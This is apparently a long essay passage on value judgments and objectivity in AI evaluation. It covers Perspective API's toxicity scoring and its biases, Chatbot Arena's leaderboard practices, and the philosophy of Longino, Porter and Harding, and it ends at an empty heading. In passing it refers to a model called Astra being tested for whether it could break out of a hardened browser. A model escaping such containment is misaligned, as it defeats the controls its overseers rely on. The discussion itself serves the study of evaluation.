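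In the library example, harmful medical advice is the concept, doses above the maximum printed on the packet are the construct, and a rater who checks answers against the packet is the instrument. The team makes most of the value judgments when it chooses the construct, because it decides that overdoses matter and that scaring people away from taking their pills doesn't, or matters less than having something easy to count. Building the instrument is more technical, since whether a rater has read the packet correctly is a matter of fact. But the team still needs a rule for vague answers ("take a couple more if it still hurts"), and setting that rule again involves inductive risk. Finally, someone has to choose a threshold for how many overdoses are too many.

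Designers of AI ethics measures often leave others to decide which scores are acceptable. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 papers, mostly published between 2017 and 2023. Many of the measures lacked guidance on setting a meaningful threshold, so a company could get a precise number without knowing whether it was bad. There was also little documentation of how the measures related to harms that users experience. About 57% of them assessed the model and 43% its output, but only 25% assessed how people interact with that output.

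### The Perspective API

The toxicity score is the best-documented example of this process in AI. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017. Approved websites and researchers could send it a short text and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, free of charge. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, many of them from publishers who used it to moderate comments. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

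Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training text. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of a discussion. This was a reasonable attempt at the escape described above, because it tied an evaluative word to behaviour observable in principle. Hartmann and colleagues object that the behaviour is less regular than Jigsaw assumed. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tended to grow larger than others. Total activity can rise while particular people leave, so these findings don't refute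 the definition. But they do suggest that whether a comment drives someone away depends on the reader, and Perspective gave a text the same score regardless of who wrote or read it.

The tool's scores were based on a different definition of toxicity from the one its users read. The published definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive people away. The instructions for the raters whose labels trained the tool required only one of these two conditions. Swearing about a bus timetable could therefore count as toxic even if nobody would leave over it, and so could a polite description of a surgical operation that made squeamish readers leave.

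In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) reported that their early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained the classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where some words for groups of people appeared far more often in toxic comments than in other comments.

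| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |

The classifiers had in effect learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity. The team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words, then tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences. Differences in false-alarm rates between the words fell by about 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, which is good evidence that the team had found a real cause of the disparity, though most of it remained. The public tool had a similar problem. A 2017 Engadget article, as summarised by the open casebook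 library H2O, reported that "I am a black sex worker" received a high toxicity score.

Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, but it gave users no version numbers and announced only some of the updates. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them in a toxic way. They compared the scores published in 2020 with new ones from February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. They report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but their own counts, from 21,744 to 11,676, give 46%. Some of the changes were obvious corrections, such as the drop from 0.87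 to 0.01 in the toxicity score of a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang.

They also rescored text from the 37 models in HELM, which relied on Perspective for its toxicity results. On the main measure, 13 models got a different score, which caused 24 changes in rank, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone choosing among them would seldom have chosen wrongly. But any researcher who compared a new score with one from an older paper was using results from two different versions of Perspective. HELM's designers had been open about their own choices, but that could not protect their results from changes Jigsaw made without telling them.

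Using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model causes a different problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flags too much harmless African American English as toxic, so a developer who filters with it discards a lot of harmless text in that dialect and leaves the model less of it to learn from. In experiments, common techniques for making models less toxic have had a similar effect, raising prediction errors more on African American English than on white-aligned English. Grading the model with Perspective doesn't reveal this loss, and the model may even get a better grade because it seldom writes in the dialect. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative, so the size of the effect is unclear.

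Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service for 31 December 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement or check a suspicious one. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and drawn up requirements for a successor. Jigsaw's construct will remain in use after the tool closes because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. This is a clearer example of path dependence than any in the history of SuperGLUE.

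### Measurement errors and value judgments

Much of what went wrong with Perspective was measurement error. Jigsaw and its critics agree that "I am a gay man" isn't toxic, and it clearly doesn't meet Jigsaw's own definition. The same is true of the football club example. Perspective also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, and it processed only the first 501 characters of a text. Anyone can object to these failures without having a view on what toxicity ought to mean, and they would still be failures if the value-free ideal were correct. "I am a gay man" is therefore a poor example for showing that benchmarks contain values.

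An error can do moral harm without coming from a moral judgment. Dixon and colleagues make this point by separating unintended bias, a fault in the model, from unfairness, which depends on how people use the model. For example, a model might give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention being gay. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss being gay there. If moderators review high-scoring comments first, the harmless ones that mention being gay may appear sooner than others. If the moderators publish all the comments together, the bias may not disadvantage anyone.

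Values are easier to find in the definition of toxicity. Jigsaw judged a comment toxic by whether it would make people leave a discussion, which treats keeping people in the conversation as the thing to protect. A rude reply that drives out a bully therefore counts as toxic too. Whether rudeness alone should be enough is another value judgment, which Jigsaw made one way in its definition and the opposite way in its instructions to raters.

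Researchers made a further judgment when they chose the score, such as 0.5 or 0.7, above which they called a text toxic. Jigsaw scaled the scores as if half of all comments were toxic, whereas about 10% were toxic in the Wikipedia test data of Dixon and colleagues. If a score of 0.7 is an accurate probability when half of comments are toxic, the probability falls to about 20% when only one in ten is. That correction is arithmetic, but whether a moderator should delete a comment with a 20% chance of being toxic also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. By the cost formula for releasing a model, deleting it is worthwhile only if leaving up a toxic comment is at least about four times as bad as deleting a harmless one.

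The bias against African American English is harder to classify. Raters may have misunderstood the dialect and seen hostility where there was none, which would be a factual mistake. Or they may have understood it and thought it rude, which would be a judgment about whose manners are normal. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a later paper by Jigsaw's team, lists raters' biases, the make-up of the online users and the way researchers select comments for labelling as possible causes of skewed toxicity models. Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can measure the disparity but can't explain it.

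The case therefore gives only limited support to the dominance claim. One very large company controlled a criterion that much of the field depended on, and many of the errors affected people with less power. But the error whose cause is best understood came from abusive Wikipedia comments, and Jigsaw tried to correct that error.

The company was also unusually open for a commercial provider. It published the failure, released training data, gave guidance on thresholds and later ran a public competition on bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism isn't evidence that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect. A company trying to hide its tool's biases is unlikely to have held a competition about them, so the simplest version of the concealment claim, that the makers kept quiet, is mostly false here. They did keep quiet about some things, including the raters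 and many of the updates.

People who used the tool often left out even what Jigsaw had disclosed. Hartmann and colleagues describe papers that used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning that it was designed for something else. The score can be a poor measure of these other things. When other researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best result at any cut-off was 0.33 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. As with the overdose count, the problem lay in how people used a technical definition. Jigsaw had stipulated a meaning for "toxic", but people used the score as if it covered offensive language in general. Hartmann and colleagues don't say how many of the 241 papers did this, so it is hard to know how common it was.

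Some newer tools, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take their definition of harmful text from a written instruction, so whoever writes the instruction chooses the definition. A user who adopts someone else's wording can forget that the definition exists more easily than the person who wrote it, and the people whose comments the model classifies may never see it.

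## What objectivity can mean without value-neutrality

Between updates, Perspective API gave a text the same score no matter who submitted it. In that sense it was objective, even though it scored some harmless sentences as toxic. People who argue about whether a benchmark is objective often mean different things by the word. Douglas has counted eight senses, as Freedman (2009) notes in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*. Four are enough to explain most disputes about benchmarks.

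The most ambitious sense of objectivity is a description of the world that leaves out every observer's perspective, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere". For example, a room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature is the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the prospects for a science of this kind "fairly slim". They are probably even slimmer for safety, since a dose that is safe for an adult may kill a child.

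A more modest kind of objectivity is following a fixed procedure. The Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic, without political bargaining. Any two officials who calculate the index correctly will get the same increase, even though the index rests on the disputed ethical claim that people are better off with whatever they prefer.

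People also call a finding objective when a community still agrees on it after serious criticism, or when it is faithful to the facts. For benchmarks, being faithful to the facts means measuring what the designers say they measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends that researchers state what they want to infer from a score, specify the conditions under which the inference would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference accordingly. Many designers do much less. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

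RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity test scored with Perspective, is objective in some of these senses but not others. It follows a fixed procedure as long as Jigsaw doesn't change the scoring. It is less faithful to the facts, because Perspective flags too much harmless African American English. Branford and Kraft describe it as the accepted standard for toxicity, so there is wide agreement on it, but researchers kept using it without fixing many of the faults critics had found. It isn't a view from nowhere, because its scores reflect the judgments of raters whom Jigsaw never described.

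A critic who finds a value judgment in a benchmark has shown only that the benchmark reflects a particular point of view. It could still follow a fixed procedure, withstand criticism and measure what its designers say it measures.

### Haraway and the view from nowhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), the feminist historian of science Donna Haraway calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick", and objects to it because it lets people avoid responsibility. One of her examples is a National Geographic volume with pictures of the outer planets. People had assembled and coloured the pictures from a space probe's digital signals, but the volume invited readers to feel that they were simply looking at the planets. Every instrument picks up some things and misses others, and someone decides how to turn its signals into a picture. If those decisions are hidden, nobody can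 ask the people who made them for a justification.

Haraway also rejects relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other. She calls it the "mirror twin" of the god trick because relativists, too, avoid taking a position that they would have to defend. She complains that feminists who reduced science to rhetoric had given themselves "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". She wants faithful accounts of a real world, and thinks people can get them only from particular positions, by being open about where they stand and comparing what they see with what others see. She warns against romanticising the views of people with less power.

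On this view, "Very Good by American norms" would be a situated claim, while AILuminate's plain "Very Good" is a small god trick.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) applies Haraway's argument to methods for explaining a model's decisions. These methods estimate how much each input, such as a person's income, influenced the result. Their designers often call certain properties "desirable" without saying for whom, and some hope for a universal benchmark that would rank all the methods. A single ranking would hide the mixed results for SHAP, a popular method. In one study it did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, while in another its explanations fitted human intuition well.

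This is good evidence that the best method depends on its purpose, but weaker evidence for Haraway's view that what people can see depends on their social position, since data scientists of any background might find SHAP unhelpful for the same task. Haraway also gives little guidance on what to do when two situated claims conflict. If one group of raters finds a joke hateful and another finds it harmless, both can be completely open about the perspective they judge from and still disagree.

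### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that social values can enter science through the background assumptions that link evidence to theory. Suppose researchers find that a hormone and a behaviour tend to occur together. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones regulate such processes and aren't just a side effect of them. Researchers seldom state such assumptions because they take them for granted. No mechanical method can remove these assumptions, but people who don't share them are more likely to notice them.

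Longino therefore treats objectivity as a feature of communities. A community is objective to the degree that criticism can change what it believes and does. She sets four conditions. There must be venues where critics can raise objections, and the community must take up criticism by responding and changing over time. It must have public standards that critics can appeal to. Finally, qualified people must have equal intellectual authority, whatever their background. (Longino now calls this equality "tempered".)

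Under these conditions, a community can keep an assumption that a critic has shown to be optional, as long as it doesn't conflict with agreed data or with the community's other assumptions, values or goals. But its members must admit that the assumption is optional and be less confident in what they based on it.

Chatbot Arena is a good test case because researchers have studied it closely, although it ranks chatbots by popularity, not safety. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

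Arena provides fairly good venues for criticism. Its organisers publish the ranking code and some of the data, and they discussed the complaints with Singh and colleagues. But critics can't object to practices they don't know about. Singh and colleagues learned only through those discussions that some companies were testing several versions of a model in private. They also found that the organisers had silently retired 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired.

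**Uptake of criticism.** Arena's record is mixed. In 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model, which reached second place with expressive, emoji-filled answers that the public version didn't give. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the organisers responded by releasing over 2,000 of the contests and changing their policy. They also thanked Singh and colleagues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said they planned improvements. However, they had already promised in a December 2024 policy to show models to voters at a consistent rate, and Singh and colleagues continued to find large differences in those rates.

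Arena's organisers also rejected some of the criticism. Singh and colleagues had reported that identical models could get different scores, and the organisers replied that Singh and colleagues had left out the margins of error, which overlapped. Rejecting criticism with reasons, as the organisers did here, is compatible with uptake.

**Public standards.** Singh and colleagues say that Arena never published its policy of letting selected companies test many versions in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena denies favouring anyone and says any provider may submit as many versions as it has capacity for.

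Even if that is true, the option to withdraw scores rewards companies that submit many versions. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, each with a 95% margin of error of ±20 points, and keeps the one with the best score. On average, luck alone will make that score about 20 points too high until further votes correct it.

**Equal intellectual authority.** Anyone can vote in the Arena, but companies don't benefit equally from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received about 30%. In one experiment, raising Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training data increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

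This is an inequality of resources, but Longino's condition concerns whose arguments count. There is less evidence about that. The critics who got a hearing worked for an AI company and well-known universities, so this case doesn't show how the organisers would have treated the same complaint from an ordinary voter.

### Does diverse criticism lead to truth?

Arena could meet all four conditions and still rank a charming model above an accurate one, if voters prefer charm. Freedman's main objection to Longino is similar. She accepts that values get into science through background assumptions, but argues that what Longino calls objectivity is only agreement within a community. Scientific communities have agreed on theories that turned out to be false, and making a community more diverse doesn't guarantee that it will agree on a true one.

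Freedman concludes that the value of diversity is political. Diversity exposes research to a wider range of human needs, which she considers reason enough to want it. This political account also helps to explain why diversity of race and gender matters more than diversity of height, because it allows us to ask who benefits from research and who bears its burdens.

Longino answers that the world limits what a community can successfully believe. A road map and a relief map of the same region can both be right, because they serve different purposes, but the terrain determines whether each is accurate. Similarly, nobody can cure hunger by reading tea leaves, even if everyone agrees that it works. Freedman replies that Longino assumes without argument that there is a world that reliably exposes bad standards.

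That may be a gap in Longino's philosophy, but it is a small problem for someone testing whether a model can hack, because Astra either broke out of the hardened browser or it didn't. Longino's answer is less convincing for toxicity, where the only sign of a wrong score may be that some people disagree with it.

Freedman also concedes that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot a hidden assumption. If each of 20 critics independently has a 5% chance of noticing one, the chance that at least one of them will is about 64%. If all 20 share the assumption, that chance is close to zero. Freedman wants a guarantee that diverse criticism leads to truth. No method of testing can give one, but better odds of finding a mistake surely benefit knowledge as well as politics.

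The size of the benefit depends on who the critics are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether non-scientists should have as much authority as trained scientists, and doubts that more democratic science would be more reliable. Longino admits that when everyone in a community shares an assumption, surviving internal criticism may even strengthen it, so she wants criticism from other communities too. Branford and Kraft think AI research has this problem, because the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and profit from their use.

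Diversity can be valuable for a safety verdict in two ways. A nurse may know that an answer about medicines is dangerous, which helps testers get the facts right. The patients who would suffer from a mistake may have no special knowledge, but they have a claim to help decide how much the mistake should count.

### Fixed rules as a restraint on power

The historian Theodore Porter gives strong reasons to hesitate before replacing numbers with the judgment of thoughtful people, even if the numbers contain values. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argues that officials and scientists adopt strict numerical rules mainly where they lack other people's trust. Weaker professions have to show their calculations because they can't rely on discretion as members of a secure elite can.

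Tax is his simplest example. If a government asked everyone to contribute a fair share, people would stress their hardships and their services to society. If experts decided what each person owed, citizens would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Detailed rules are tedious, and accountants make a living finding loopholes in them, but hardly anyone would prefer the alternatives.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals, is a more political example. For years, it worked with members of Congress who wanted projects for their own districts and didn't look too closely at the figures. A 1936 law required the expected benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways that opposed the projects could then challenge the Corps' estimates in public, and the engineers had to explain how they had predicted freight traffic and chosen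 interest rates. Few of these challenges succeeded, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion.

The people who gain most from fixed rules may be those with the least influence. In Florin and Porter's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter imagines a welfare system in which a few officials pay benefits according to their own judgement of who needs them. The officials might favour people close to them without meaning any harm, and the system would be especially bad for anyone they saw as different. Porter says rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality".

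This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to replace benchmarks with judgment on behalf of the powerless. AILuminate's published formula grades a small developer with no connections at MLCommons the same way it grades Google. Chatbot Arena seems to have been least fair where its organisers had the most discretion, and Singh and colleagues mostly recommend stricter rules. They want Arena to publish every score permanently, limit how many versions a company may test in private, and retire the same share of open and closed models.

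Fixed rules also make criticism easier. The railways could criticize the Corps' estimates because the Corps had to produce them, and Longino's condition of public standards is much the same requirement.

Porter acknowledges that rules have drawbacks. Some disciplines have narrowed their subjects to suit their statistics, much as MLCommons left bias out of AILuminate because its single-prompt test couldn't detect it. A fixed procedure also leaves open who should choose it. When the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their different methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory results, and the agencies fought over the dam for more than ten years.

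### Companies that can rewrite their own rules

Porter's examples depend on people being unable to change the rules that bind them. Taxpayers can't amend the tax code. The Corps could exaggerate a project's benefits, but only Congress could repeal the requirement to show them. AI companies, by contrast, often write the rules they promise to follow.

Chatbot Arena's policy has changed in small ways, which outsiders can notice only because the organisers published each version. In 2024, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that the organisers released data from the platform, and it mentioned no limit. By September 2025, LMArena promised only "a fraction of the data". It had also started a public log of changes to its methods, complete from that month. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says the log is complete from July 2025, perhaps because someone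 added two months of older entries.

OpenAI's rules matter much more. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, its published framework probably made it harder for the company to carry on as before, though nobody outside can know what it would have done without one. But Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework at about the same time. A company in this position can raise a threshold that has become inconvenient, and staff can then apply the new threshold as strictly as the old one.

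A fixed procedure can stop a company from treating two models differently under one rule, but it can't stop the company from changing the rule for both. Porter notes in the interview that the authority to deviate from the rules gives people power. The authority to rewrite them is at least as useful. Publishing each version of the rule still helps, because outsiders can compare the versions and demand reasons for the changes. They could judge a revision better if the company announced it in advance and reported how its current models would fare under both the old and new rules.

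## Whether marginalised standpoints reveal hidden values

Comparing two versions of a rule shows what its writers changed, but not the assumptions they kept without noticing. Longino would invite critics from other communities to look for such assumptions. Standpoint theorists are more specific about whom to invite, because they expect the most useful criticism to start from the lives of marginalised people, meaning those with less power in society.

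### From Marx to Harding

The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces standpoint epistemology to Hegel, who argued that people can understand the relation between master and slave better by starting from the slave's activities. Marx, Engels and Lukács later made a similar argument about workers under capitalism.

In the 1970s, several feminists independently adapted the argument to women. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock held that people in some social positions can't see how human beings really relate to one another, however well they mean. The sociologist Dorothy Smith pointed out that women did most of the housework and care, which left powerful men free for abstract work. The better the women did it, the less it looked like work to these men. Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, argued that starting from the lives of poor Black women,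 some of whom couldn't read, reveals truths about the lives of intellectuals, both Black and white. Harding drew on all three to develop a general method for research.

Standpoint theorists differ on details, but Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, identify three theses that they generally share:

- Situated knowledge: what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
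- Achievement: a standpoint is a set of concepts, skills and habits of attention that people achieve by reflecting together on oppression and resisting it.
- Epistemic advantage: the standpoints of marginalised groups can give the people who achieve them better access to knowledge about some subjects.

The achievement thesis is the one critics most often overlook. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, points out that a woman may notice sexism because it is directed at her, but that she needs more than that experience to understand how it affects the way colleagues receive her testimony. People reach this understanding through what Toole calls consciousness-raising, in which they meet, compare experiences, and find and name patterns. Toole compares this to medical training. A patient and a doctor can both see a flushed face and a racing heart, but only the doctor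 infers high blood pressure.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, standpoint theorists usually claim this advantage only for politically contested subjects connected with a group's subordination. It could therefore matter a great deal when scoring toxicity but very little when testing whether Astra can break out of a web browser.

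### Strong objectivity

Harding argues that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak because it removes only the values on which researchers differ. Scientists normally catch bias when one team's politics distort a result and teams with different politics fail to reproduce it. But if every team shares the bias, they will all get the same result and take their agreement as confirmation.

Harding's remedy is strong objectivity. She argues that researchers should put themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as the things they study, and ask what led them to choose their problem, concepts and hypotheses. Traditional accounts of scientific method omit these choices and focus on how scientists test a hypothesis they already have. Harding wants the questioning to start from marginalised lives because people who benefit from an arrangement seldom ask why it exists.

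In *Strong objectivity* (1995), Harding separates objectivity from neutrality. She argues that neutrality becomes an obstacle when distorting interests have shaped a research project from the start. In such a project, anyone who questions the founding assumption appears to be bringing politics into science, while those who leave it unquestioned appear neutral.

Harding also considers the objection that neutrality could remain the goal, with starting from marginalised lives as a better method of reaching it. Her wish to remove loyalty to femininity from research, as well as loyalty to masculinity, seems to support this. She answers that results will always carry some assumptions of their time, and that it would be odd to rely on political commitments to reach a neutral result.

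Her first answer shows that researchers won't fully reach neutrality, but they could still aim for it. Her second answer is weaker, because Harding herself observes in a later essay, *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, that military motives don't make weapons less reliable. By the same reasoning, a political motive could lead someone to a fact that is true regardless of anyone's politics. A defender of the value-free ideal could therefore accept most of strong objectivity as a method, and someone checking a benchmark would do much the same work under either position.

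### The argument applied to a safety criterion

The standpoint critique of a safety criterion can be put like this:

1. What people notice depends partly on their position in society.
2. The people who write and check a safety criterion mostly occupy similar, fairly privileged positions, so they share some assumptions that none of them notices.
3. Some members of the marginalised groups that the criterion affects can notice these assumptions, because they live with the results and have worked out together what causes them.
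4. A criterion is more objective when people have found and examined the assumptions behind it.
5. Therefore, testers who want an objective criterion should examine it starting from the lives of those groups.

Suppose an online forum uses a filter that removes every comment containing the word "queer". Many gay people have reclaimed this slur and now use it for themselves with pride or affection. A developer who learned the word as an insult will think the filter is working. The data may seem to support this view, since "queer" was overrepresented in the toxic comments that Dixon and colleagues studied.

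A gay woman who uses the forum is well placed to notice that something is wrong with the filter. It removes her friends' announcements of a queer book club, and she can tell a friend's use of "queer" from a stranger's. She may also see hostile comments about gay people stay up because they contain no slur. Fazelpour and Fleisher mention real models that failed to classify homophobic content as hate speech. She can notice these problems without unusual powers of perception because she has more evidence than the developer and a stronger motive to look at it.

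Finding the assumption behind the removals takes more work. If she and other users compare what was removed, they may realise that the filter treats a word as equally harmful whoever uses it. Part of this is a factual mistake, because a book club announcement isn't an insult on any sensible definition. But if the developers knew about such removals and accepted them in order to catch slurs, they made a value judgment about whose conversations mattered less. The users' questions could reveal that judgment even if nobody had tried to hide it.

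### Why prefer one partial view to another?

The first premise leads to the bias paradox, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists among the theory's main controversies. If everyone's knowledge is partial, then so is the gay user's, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer her view to the developer's. Even calling the developer biased seems to require an unbiased standard, which standpoint theorists say nobody has.

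Harding replies that even if all views are partial, some are more partial than others. She is not a relativist. For example, scientists once claimed that a woman's uterus wandered around her body when she studied mathematics, and Harding thinks this is as false as the claim that the earth is flat. In her view, social positions differ in how well they help people question accepted beliefs, and an unexamined position of power helps least.

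*Feminist Epistemology* reports another objection, that standpoint theorists can't explain which standpoints are privileged without arguing in a circle. To know that gay users see the filter more accurately, we would already need an accurate view of the filter.

Anyone can avoid the circle in this case by reading a sample of the removed comments and counting the insults. The user's position explains why she asked for the count, but it doesn't affect the total. This works only if people agree on what an insult is. If they disagree about a sarcastic joke, the count depends on whose reading they use, and the paradox returns. The paradox is therefore a minor problem for the claim that marginalised people can find mistakes, but a larger one for the claim that they judge doubtful cases better.

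### Whether the developers share a blind spot

The second premise is a factual claim that won't be true of every team. Jigsaw's own staff published the evidence that their classifiers gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". Some of them may have been gay, but either way the company didn't depend on outsiders to find the problem.

A critic who says that a team has a blind spot therefore needs evidence about that team. Standpoint theory can't provide this, since it is about what happens when a group shares a privileged position. The argument's second premise assumes much of the dominance claim, so citing the argument as support for that claim would be a mistake.

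### Groups whose members disagree

The third premise is open to the objection that standpoint theorists treat groups as uniform. A gay man who remembers "queer" mainly as a word people shouted at him before beating him may be glad that the filter removes it. He would then want the opposite of what the woman with the book club wants, even though they belong to the same group.

Harding replies that there is no typical woman's life, and that feminists have learned from starting with many different lives, some of them in conflict. This is a good answer for finding questions. The man remembers what the filter protects people from, and the woman has experienced what they lose because of it. But Harding's answer doesn't help much in deciding whether to keep the filter.

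Some standpoint theorists tied insight closely to membership in a marginalised group. Collins called Black women's angle of vision "unavailable to others". Tilton (2024) objects in *That's Above My Paygrade* that if only marginalised people can achieve a standpoint, and nobody can properly understand their oppression without one, everyone else has an excuse for staying ignorant.

Tilton compares two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape lent support to the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists, as Angela Davis later pointed out. Gerda Lerner had already criticised the same myth in 1972. Being white probably made Brownmiller's mistake easier to make, but Lerner's criticism shows that it wasn't inevitable. If Tilton is right, a straight developer can learn to see what is wrong with the filter, and being straight doesn't excuse not trying.

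### Whether oppression itself gives the advantage

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but thinks this is because they tend to have more relevant experiences and stronger motives. In Dror's view, other people can acquire much of the same knowledge, except some that depends on what an experience feels like. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, take up the related question of whether being oppressed gives people an advantage that lies in their emotions. According to Toole, Dror also warns that oppression can mislead people, for example by persuading them to accept the ideology that justifies it.

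Standpoint theorists can concede nearly all of this, because the third premise is only that some members of a group can notice the problem. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a short essay on how to gather evidence, turns Dror's point into practical advice. An investigator who knows nothing about two people except that one belongs to an oppressed group should ask that person about oppression. If she then learns about their experiences, motives and contacts, she should rely on those instead. Anyone checking the filter should therefore talk to a straight moderator who has handled hundreds of complaints from gay users before talking to a gay employee who has never used a forum.

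This advice makes standpoint theory more plausible but less distinctive. Mechanics know more about engines than drivers do for much the same reason, and explaining this requires no special theory. The theory's remaining distinctive claim is that organising against a particular kind of oppression gives people concepts that experience alone doesn't.

### What exclusion takes away

Marginalised people often have less schooling, less free time and fewer contacts in the institutions that affect them. In Persuasion's *You Just Won't Understand*, the philosopher Rachel Fraser says that scholars in this debate are intensely aware of how disadvantage damages people's knowledge. With safety criteria, the most serious gap is probably access to data. The woman on the forum hears from friends about a few removed comments. She can't see how many slurs the filter caught, what proportion of removals were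 mistakes or what the developers trained it on. The company can see all this, so it has the epistemic advantage on these questions.

Harding's position already allows for this. She writes that marginalised lives supply scientific problems and research agendas, "not the solutions", and that the answers may lie in what people at the centre of power believe and do. The user can ask why the filter removes her friends' comments, and the explanation may be in the company's training data. But someone has to let her ask and then investigate. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, argues that diversity brings its benefits only if institutions also counter epistemic injustice, which includes dismissing what people say because of who they are.

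Missing data also limits what outside criticism can achieve, as it did with Perspective, whose raters were undocumented. If a company keeps its data secret, even a very perceptive group of users may never be able to answer the questions it raises.

### How to test the advantage

Toole cites theoretical models and some empirical cases in support of the advantage, but she acknowledges that it remains controversial and that it is hard to tell who has achieved a standpoint. The second difficulty is serious, because if gay users found nothing wrong with a filter, a defender of the advantage could always say that those users hadn't achieved the standpoint.

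Researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance who counts. They might give the same 1,000 removed comments to four teams: the filter's developers, gay people who have never thought about moderation, members of a gay organisation that has dealt with it for years, and straight people trained by that organisation. Each team would list the faults it found, and a separate panel would check them against the forum's published definition of an insult.

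If the situated knowledge thesis is right, the untrained gay team should find faults that the developers miss. If the achievement thesis is right, the organisation's members should find more faults than the untrained team, and the straight people they trained should do well too. If the developers found as many faults as anyone else, the second premise would be false for this filter. This test would measure how well people find mistakes. A test for value judgments would be harder to design, since the panel would have no agreed answer to check against.

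### How AI researchers use the theory

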